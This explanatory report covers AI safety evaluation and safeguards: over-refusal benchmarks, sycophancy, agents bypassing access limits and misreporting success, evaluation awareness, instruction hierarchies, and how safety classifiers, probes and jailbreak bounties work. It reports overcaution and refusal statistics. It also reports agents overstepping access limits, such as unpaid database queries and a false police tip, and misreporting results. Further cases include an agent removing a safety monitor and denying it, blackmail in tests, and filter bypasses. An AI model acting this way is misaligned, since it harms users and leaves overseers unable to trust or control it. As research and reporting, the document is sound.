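Benchmarks for over-refusal usually contain harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model can do well on such a test by refusing nothing, so a good benchmark needs risky requests too. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) has 141 biology research prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set share the same task and differ only in their level of biological risk, which is benign, borderline or dual-use. This prevents a model from looking careful merely because the risky prompts come from a different branch of biology. The benchmark also includes 15 prompts that any model should refuse.

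Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 frontier models tested on these prompts in May 2026. Three of the models failed to refuse even the prompts that every model should have refused.

The refusal rate was a poor measure of judgment. Weidener and Brkić preferred Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. For refusals, it is the share of risky requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refuses every risky request and no harmless ones scores 1, and one that refuses everything, or nothing, scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. The model with the 94.6% refusal rate must have refused at least 83% of the benign prompts if that figure covers the three risk levels equally, even if it refused every prompt at the other two levels.

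Judgment can get worse from one release to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts. Several Claude models have come out since, so this result is little evidence of how the current ones perform.

A high J also requires a model to refuse the riskier prompts, even though Weidener and Brkić describe their prompts as legitimate research. That choice is debatable, because a developer whose rules allow dual-use research would count some of those refusals as errors. Nine of the 18 models also hedged but helped on dual-use prompts, which a simple count of refusals doesn't capture.

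Some complaints about overcaution don't involve a visible refusal. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that users doing machine-learning research accused Claude models of undermining their work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, but that it had limited some AI research skills when training Fable 5.2. A user who gets poor code can't easily tell whether the model lacks the skill, misjudged the request or made a mistake.

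### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model's responses were aimed at pleasing people, including by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The user in the earlier example who wanted encouragement to stop a medicine would have been at particular risk.

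OpenAI's early explanation was that the update had changed the balance of its reward signals. The existing signals covered matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

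Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules discouraged it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

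The user trial was badly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had just begun to use as a reward. A model trained to get approval would score well on those ratings.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process, which should catch the same fault if it recurs, though the company conceded that its evaluations won't catch everything.

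### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Four months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a failure that better tests of single answers would have missed. Writing after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, the company said its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges. As a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

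OpenAI didn't explain why this happens. Part of the reason is probably that there are vastly more possible long conversations than short ones, so no set of training examples can cover them well. Once a conversation has taken on a certain tone, the model's tendency to continue as before, which helps make refusals shallow, may also contribute.

A long conversation can also change what a request means. A question about bridge heights is ordinary from a tourist but alarming from someone who has spent an hour describing despair. To judge the question, the model has to connect it with something the person wrote much earlier, perhaps in another conversation.

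OpenAI has since reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, that training with advice from more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry facts about a serious risk from one conversation to the next. In tests of long conversations, safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, so the summaries don't seem to have made everyday answers worse.

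OpenAI reports the improvements but not the underlying success rates. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so one that grew by half must have started at two-thirds or less. Before the update, therefore, ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these suicide and self-harm tests. The tests were deliberately difficult, and failures in ordinary use would be much rarer. But these failures came well after the 2025 statement, on a problem the company had described as a priority.

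### Claude and restrictions on real websites

Models that act as agents, using websites and software to carry out a task, face a similar problem when they meet an obstacle and must judge whether to work around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed cases in which Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, bypassed limits in its own web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real site. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

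In most of these cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which the company calls persistence. This is a clear case of competing objectives, because developers reward agents for finishing tasks but also want them to respect limits, which sometimes means leaving a task unfinished. In one case, while helping a researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

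The form submission had a different cause. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone matching the description, then sent this to the police. The page contained no description. Anthropic believes the model was only producing sample content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

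A person given the same list would have understood that it covered false witness statements. The model applied the list too literally, a typical result of an unclear rule. The site had marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. Anthropic found the tip only on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and it acknowledged that alignment training alone isn't enough, at least in the short term.

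The pressure to finish also affects agents outside developers' tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the independent research organisation Transluce, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. At that rate, a programmer who uses an agent every day would encounter this several times a year.

### Whether better judgment will remove edge cases

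There is good evidence that these problems should fade as models improve. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of some simulated office scenarios. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on that evaluation, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. Developers may soon be able to make such fixes quickly. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to improve on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, and found fixes for all ten without reducing the models' abilities.

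Yet Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, also sent the false tip. The evaluation covered blackmail and similar misconduct, not web forms, so the two results together suggest that fixing a known failure gives limited protection in a new setting. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog notes the progress on blackmail and describes four further failure modes, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

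Test scores may also misstate how much judgment has improved. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of the transcripts from one audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. For three earlier models the share was between 32% and 36%. Scores would overstate a model's judgment if it behaved better when it believed it was being tested, but they can also understate it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false description made it do worse. Its handling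 of a restriction therefore depended on what it thought the task was about, which is uncertain in an edge case.

A model may also recognise a risk and proceed anyway. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. Still, the model's better understanding of the situation did not improve its decision, as one would expect if the fault lies in competing aims. Wei and colleagues predicted this in 2023. They argued that making models larger wouldn't resolve a conflict built into what training rewards, and that the models' growing abilities could widen the gap in coverage unless safety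 training grew too.

Better judgment should help most where examples are sparse, because a model that understands the reason for a rule can apply it to a language or situation that rarely appeared in its training. It will help less in the nurse example, because no model, however capable, can tell which ten of 1,000 identical messages are dangerous without more information about the senders. Where a rule is ambiguous, the developer still has to decide what it means and write that down.

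## System prompts and published rules of behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public documents that describe how a model should behave. Developers also give instructions in a system prompt, which is usually much shorter and is sent to the model with every conversation. A model can break even a clearly written rule in either.

### How a system prompt reaches the model

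Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that names its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has five roles: system (OpenAI), developer (the business that builds on the model), user, assistant (the model's replies) and tool (the output of programs such as web search). The software sets the roles of incoming messages, then turns the list into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each message starts and who sent it.

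Suppose a pharmacy's system prompt restricts the model to discussing opening hours and stock, and a customer asks about a dose. The model receives the system prompt and the question in the same sequence and processes both with the same weights. They differ in their markers, position and wording, but the model has to learn in training what those differences mean.

### How models learn whose instructions to follow

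OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules, which come only from the Spec, rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the deploying business's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that can be overridden by context alone. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. In one of the Spec's examples, a business tells the model to give an algebra student hints but never the full solution. If the student demands the solution, the model should offer a hint instead.

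Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets a similar order of trust. Claude should treat the deploying business roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and the user as a fairly trusted member of the public. A business can restrict what Claude does for users but can't direct it to act against them.

Developers teach such a ranking by training models on conflicting instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used an AI model to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model being trained for working out how the two prompts related. The intended answer follows the system prompt, rejects the conflicting part of the request, and helps with the rest.

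This works only if whatever scores the answers applies the ranking correctly. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that AI judges often preferred answers that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On one set of such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used one of them for training could teach the model to put the user's instructions above the system prompt.

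### Why the ranking is not a permission

A language model has no built-in check that enforces its instructions. Training has only made some continuations more likely than others, so the wording of a request can affect whether the model follows them. By contrast, when someone tries to open an administrator-only file, the operating system compares their account with a list and refuses an unauthorised account however the request is worded.

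Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava tested this in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), using 1,080 harmless tasks with conflicting instructions. In one, the business's policy requires field names written like accountName, the user wants account-name, and a tool's output specifies ACCOUNT_NAME. Two other sources specify two more styles. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the tool output, which has no authority under OpenAI's ranking.

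Across the tests, when a business's instruction conflicted with a later one, the Qwen 3 models followed the business's instruction in 6–17% of the replies that followed one of the two. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which the company trained to rank messages by source, did so in 63% and 76%. Counting replies that followed neither instruction lowers the gpt-oss figures to 35% and 51%. Training is the most likely reason for the gap between the families, although their chat formats also differ.

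In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the business's policy less often when it came in the system message than when the same labelled text came in a user message. The software also puts its tool descriptions in the system message, so Laddha and colleagues can't say whether the policy's role or its position caused the difference. When the models followed one side of a conflict, they mentioned the conflict or hedged in under 3% of replies, so a business would seldom learn from a reply that the model hadn't followed its instruction.

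*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined the internal signals of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which usually followed the user when the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt. The signals predicted which instruction the model would follow, and adjusting them raised its obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The experiment covered only four conflicts, all about matters such as format and style, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the balance of signals within the network.

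A developer can also state in the system prompt which instructions take priority. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) lists sample wordings, including a statement that user messages cannot override higher-priority rules. Such a statement may help, but it is only one of the pieces of text that influence the model's response. The paper's main finding is that system prompts change how readily a model refuses more than how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

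### How often models keep to the ranking

In July 2026, the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026). The tests included 499 conflicts between system prompt and user, and 1,824 in which text returned by a tool interfered with the user's task. Each configuration went through the tests five times.

| Model | Kept to the system prompt over the user | Kept to the user's task over tool text |
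|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The models also failed 3.4% of the system-prompt tests that contained no conflict, so conflict does not explain every failure. The wording of the rule mattered too. On a matched set of direct requests, models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time on average, and 93.2% of the time when the system prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override it. Results also varied by type of rule. Limits on which topics to discuss held in 97.1% of cases, but a ban on using any tools held in only 53.2%.

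The best of these models were very reliable, and their developers have since released newer ones. But each test had only one user message, so the results are weak evidence about long conversations. Even a 1.7% failure rate would mean that a model breaks its rule in 170 of every 10,000 conflicts. That may be acceptable for a ban on naming competitors, but it is not acceptable for a ban on helping with weapons.

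### Published rules, running prompt and learned behaviour

People often treat three separate things as one.

| | What it is | How an outsider can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | The developer's account of how the model should behave | Read them |
| System prompt in use | The text that enters a particular conversation | Read it, if the company publishes it, and trust that it is the same text |
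| Learned behaviour | What the model does, given its weights and the conversation | Test the model |

*OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, shows how easily system prompts can be confused with published rules. Under the heading "System Instructions", it sends readers to the Model Spec, OpenAI's main published document on the subject. The Spec explains what authority a system message has, but doesn't reproduce the system messages that ChatGPT receives. OpenAI acknowledges that businesses and users may not know those messages exist.

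OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. However, controlling side effects, such as deleted files or unwanted emails, used to be a root rule, and a user can now explicitly override it.

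OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec is written mainly for people and usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current models. OpenAI gives several reasons why models fall short of it. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and no training can cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

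A model's behaviour can differ widely from its published rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The Spec already contained a rule against lying.

Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons. Its constitution sets a few absolute limits and otherwise describes the character and judgment Anthropic wants Claude to have, whereas Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules of action. The company also uses the constitution directly in training. Claude models help write training conversations based on it and rank possible answers against it, so it acts as a guardrail through instruction tuning. A company can revise such a document quickly, but the model's behaviour doesn't change until someone retrains the model or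 changes its prompt.

### The Grok incidents

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who tag it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects. In a statement the next day, xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to the company, the change bypassed its review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or quote the added text in the statement.

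xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and did so within days. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed a software update that had given Grok a set of retired instructions for about 16 hours. xAI staff had noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. These included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging.

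None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews. By xAI's account, they led Grok to prioritize matching the thread over its other values, even when the thread was hateful. The underlying language model had not changed. Edge cases are hard because trained aims conflict in this way, but here a few sentences changed which aim took priority for every user at once. xAI removed the old code and said it would publish the new prompt.

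Days later, xAI reported that the newly released Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. According to xAI, the model generated reasoning that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, and then searched for the company's views. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this and posted the change on GitHub. Unlike the previous fault, this one came from what the model had learned, so reading the earlier prompt would not have revealed it.

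### What publishing a prompt achieves

When a company publishes its system prompts, outsiders can see what it says it tells its model and notice when that changes. Anyone who can send requests to the same model can also run it with and without the published text and measure the difference. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and phone apps since August 2024. These prompts don't cover products that other businesses build on Claude. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the published Claude 4 prompts omitted the instructions for tools such as web search.

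The July failure at xAI shows a more serious limit, because the company was already publishing Grok's prompts. Readers had found a line in them telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted it on 8 July. That line seemed a likely cause, but xAI later blamed the retired instructions, which would not have appeared in an accurate copy of the intended prompt. Outsiders couldn't check this explanation, because a file on GitHub doesn't prove which text was running.

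OpenAI instead promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. Outsiders who can't see those messages can look for signs of a breach in the model's answers, but they would struggle to tell a deliberate instruction from an accident of training.

A company may keep a prompt private because it spent months refining something a competitor could copy in a minute, or because the prompt contains confidential product details. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline to repeat a confidential prompt but not to deny that it has one. Security is another argument for privacy. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where instructions are most likely to be followed could help an attacker, though it also helps defenders.

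The security argument for keeping system prompts secret is weaker than the commercial one. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models followed restrictions on disclosing information only 82% of the time when a user pushed against them, so a company can't count on its prompt staying secret. Anthropic and xAI have also published prompts for products with millions of users. The commercial argument is strongest for a small business whose product is mostly its prompt, and much weaker for a developer whose main asset is the model.

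## Filters that check requests and answers

A filter can enforce a rule even when the model would break it. It scores requests and answers for how likely they are to be harmful, and ordinary software blocks the answer when the score passes a set threshold. But the score comes from a trained network, which can misclassify unfamiliar text just as the model can.

### From written rules to a trained filter

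Anthropic's method is the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a list of plain-language rules for what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed topics include high-school chemistry and common medications, and the blocked topics include buying or purifying restricted chemicals. They call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document that describes Claude's character.

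A page of rules is far too little to train on, so the team used a language model to expand it into examples. Most models would refuse to write the harmful ones, so the team chose a helpful-only model. It wrote requests on every topic in the list, then a harmful and a harmless answer to each, and another model discarded any refusals. The team made more examples by translating and rewording these and by adding known styles of attack. It also mixed in harmless conversations from contractors.

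The allowed topics matter as much as the blocked ones. If every chemistry example in the training data were harmful, the classifier could do well in training by flagging all chemistry.

The team then fine-tuned a language model to score each answer after every token. The main part of the loss is

loss = − Σ [ y × ln(s) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − s) ]

where y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, s is the score at a given token, and the sum runs over all the tokens. A score of 0.9 partway through a harmful answer adds about 0.1 to the loss, and the same score in a harmless answer adds 2.3. This trains the classifier to estimate from the first part of an answer whether the whole will be harmful.

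Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waited for the end would act too late. Scoring each token lets the software cut the answer off partway, but it can't take back what the user has already read. The surrounding software can also fail. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on it. (A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a system's guardrails on most harmful requests in a domain.)

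Writing the rules is harder when attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. For Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It prohibits work such as building ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes the break-in tests that companies hire security firms to run, because the filter can't determine who has permission. It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, but blocks a large fraction of them. The fourth category, benign use, covers debugging and similar work.

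### How developers set the threshold

The classifier produces a score, and the developer has to decide how high it must be to block an answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set most of their thresholds at the score that would block 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. With 100,000 conversations, the threshold would be the 100th-highest score. If that score were 0.83, the classifier would block anything that scored 0.83 or more.

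This method sets roughly how often the filter will interrupt ordinary users, but the developer has to attack the system to find out how many harmful exchanges the filter will miss.

A developer more worried about misses can lower the threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. An attack that slightly lowers a request's score may then unblock only requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model.

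Within days of the model's launch in June 2026, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the filter and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating a flaw. The government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model because the company couldn't check users' nationality. When Anthropic tested less capable models, several found the same flaws, and all the models tested could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work.

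Anthropic considered the reported bypass minor but still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic gave no figure for that increase.

People also disagree about what counts as getting past a filter. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 on topics including chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that this didn't demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards. The company has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a method adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. A method that adds nothing to existing tools gets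 a 0. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires judging what attackers could already do, and a developer has an interest in the result.

### A cheap classifier in front of a costly one

The original Anthropic design used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that this left a gap, because each classifier checked only half of the exchange and an answer can look harmless without its question. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request but needed 50% more computing power.

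To cut the cost, the team put a cheaper classifier in front. It checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a classifier roughly three times its size. If the cheap check costs 1 unit per exchange and the costly one 3, the average cost is

1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units

instead of 3. The cheap classifier accounts for 1/1.3, or 77%, of that cost, which matches the share that the team reports. Newer models and software brought further savings, and in total the cascade used less than a fifth of the computing power of the exchange classifier alone.

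The first classifier, which uses less compute than the second, can raise many false alarms because the second checks everything it flags. But a harmful exchange that the first classifier misses never reaches the second. If the first flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, together they catch about 93%. The team therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to make a system break its rules so that the developer can find the faults.

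### Probes that read the model's activations

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again, although the main model has already done so. As the model handles each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. A linear probe takes these numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. It then turns the total into a probability:

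p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. The calculation takes very little computing power. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

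A probe has to score every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. The ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm throughout that paragraph, because half of the examples containing it are labelled "harmful".

The team dealt with this in two ways. It averaged z over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger the filter. It also weighted each position's loss in proportion to e^z, using the averaged z. If z is −4 in the opening paragraph and 3 in the dangerous part, each position in the dangerous part counts about 1,100 times as much as one in the opening. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score while adding almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm, which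 is appropriate because a single flag stops the whole answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, attacks succeeded against the best probe about 1.4% of the time. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 but raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The test used old attacks, so it doesn't show how the probe would do against people trying to defeat it.

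Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The team measured the correlation between scores to see whether the probe and the classifiers tended to fail on the same exchanges. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than another separate classifier's were, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. This is plausibly because the probe uses the main model's processing of the text, while each separate classifier processes the text itself.

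Anthropic's final design uses a probe to check every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those, the filter uses a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The whole system adds about 3.5% as much computation as the original pair of classifiers did.

### What paid attackers found

Anthropic tested its first prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. An improved version, for chemical weapons only, refused over 95% of attack attempts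 in automated tests, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

The 2026 tests used eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
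|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final design, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In the paper's table, which compares the designs on a like-for-like basis, the refusal rate falls by about a third, from 0.073% for the older design to 0.05% for the final one. The paper highlights a larger fall, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% now, but those two figures come from different classifiers, rules and periods of traffic. The two designs in between refused even less than the final one. Most of the gain from the probe was in reduced computation and, probably, in resistance to attack.

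The counts are too small to be sure of an improvement. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer designs had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate, which is stronger evidence of improvement. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the filters guarded different Claude models and the team changed the rewards and the questions partway through.

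Four of the attacks on the older design got all eight questions answered, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find. No attack on the cascade or the final design got all eight answered. The only vulnerability found in the final design took 30 hours.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final design depends on how strictly the term is defined. The paper defines it as a method that works on a majority of the questions in a domain, so one that worked on six out of eight would qualify. In its results, however, the paper counts only methods that work on all eight.

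According to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore missed weaknesses that people with better tools could find, and a determined attacker might have such tools too. The paper doesn't report a similar finding for the final design, though it thanks the British and American government testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking various versions of the system.

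### Why nearly all flags are false

A refusal rate of 0.05% means the filter interrupts one exchange in 2,000. Anthropic measured this rate between December 2025 and January 2026 by running the filter on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, ten of them harmful. If the filter flags 0.05% of exchanges, it raises 5,000 flags. Even if it catches all ten harmful exchanges, the other 4,990 flags are false, so only one flag in 500 is correct. Nobody knows the true number of harmful exchanges, because nobody can count the ones that every check misses. If there were 100 and the filter caught them all, 98% of the flags would still be false.

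Even a good filter can produce more false flags than correct ones. The filter in the example wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless exchanges, which few medical tests could match, but harmless exchanges are a million times as common as harmful ones. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the developer raised it until the filter flagged only 500 exchanges, at most 2% of the flags could be correct, and the filter might miss some of the ten harmful exchanges.

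Blocking can still be worthwhile. If only one flag in 500 is right, a refusal is justified when a harmful answer would be at least 499 times as bad as a needless refusal, by the same reasoning as for the nurse's question. Help with a nerve agent would be that bad.

The same flag would be a very poor reason to punish someone. A company that closed accounts after a single flag would shut out 499 innocent people for each guilty one. Having staff check the flags first would help, but at five minutes each, it would take more than 400 hours to check 5,000 flags and find ten harmful exchanges.

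An average false-flag rate also doesn't show which users get interrupted. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and homework may never see a false flag, while a toxicologist could see several a day. That may be why Anthropic had to loosen Fable 5's biology filter, even though the overall false-flag rate for such filters is usually tiny.

### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading systems since late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards AISI had tested. The answers AISI obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

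Getting past the guardrails had become much harder, however. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts got past the earlier system's guardrails on biological misuse in ten minutes, using a method that was already public. For the later system they had to invent a method, which took over seven hours, about forty times as long. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's filters.

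That is real progress, but it comes from a single pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Protection is weaker in other subjects. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. The figures also measure only the work of finding a method. If the finder publishes it, other people can use it immediately, until the developer notices and retrains the filter.

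More capable models were not reliably safer in AISI's comparison. Scores on a standard science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted attack. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much work each company put into its defences. It also notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its filter is less capable than the model, because the model may understand text that the filter doesn't.

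AISI's 2026 results support this. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, hours of expert effort are no longer a good measure of how hard an attack is to carry out. AISI's more recent evidence has gaps, though. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI had no chance to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

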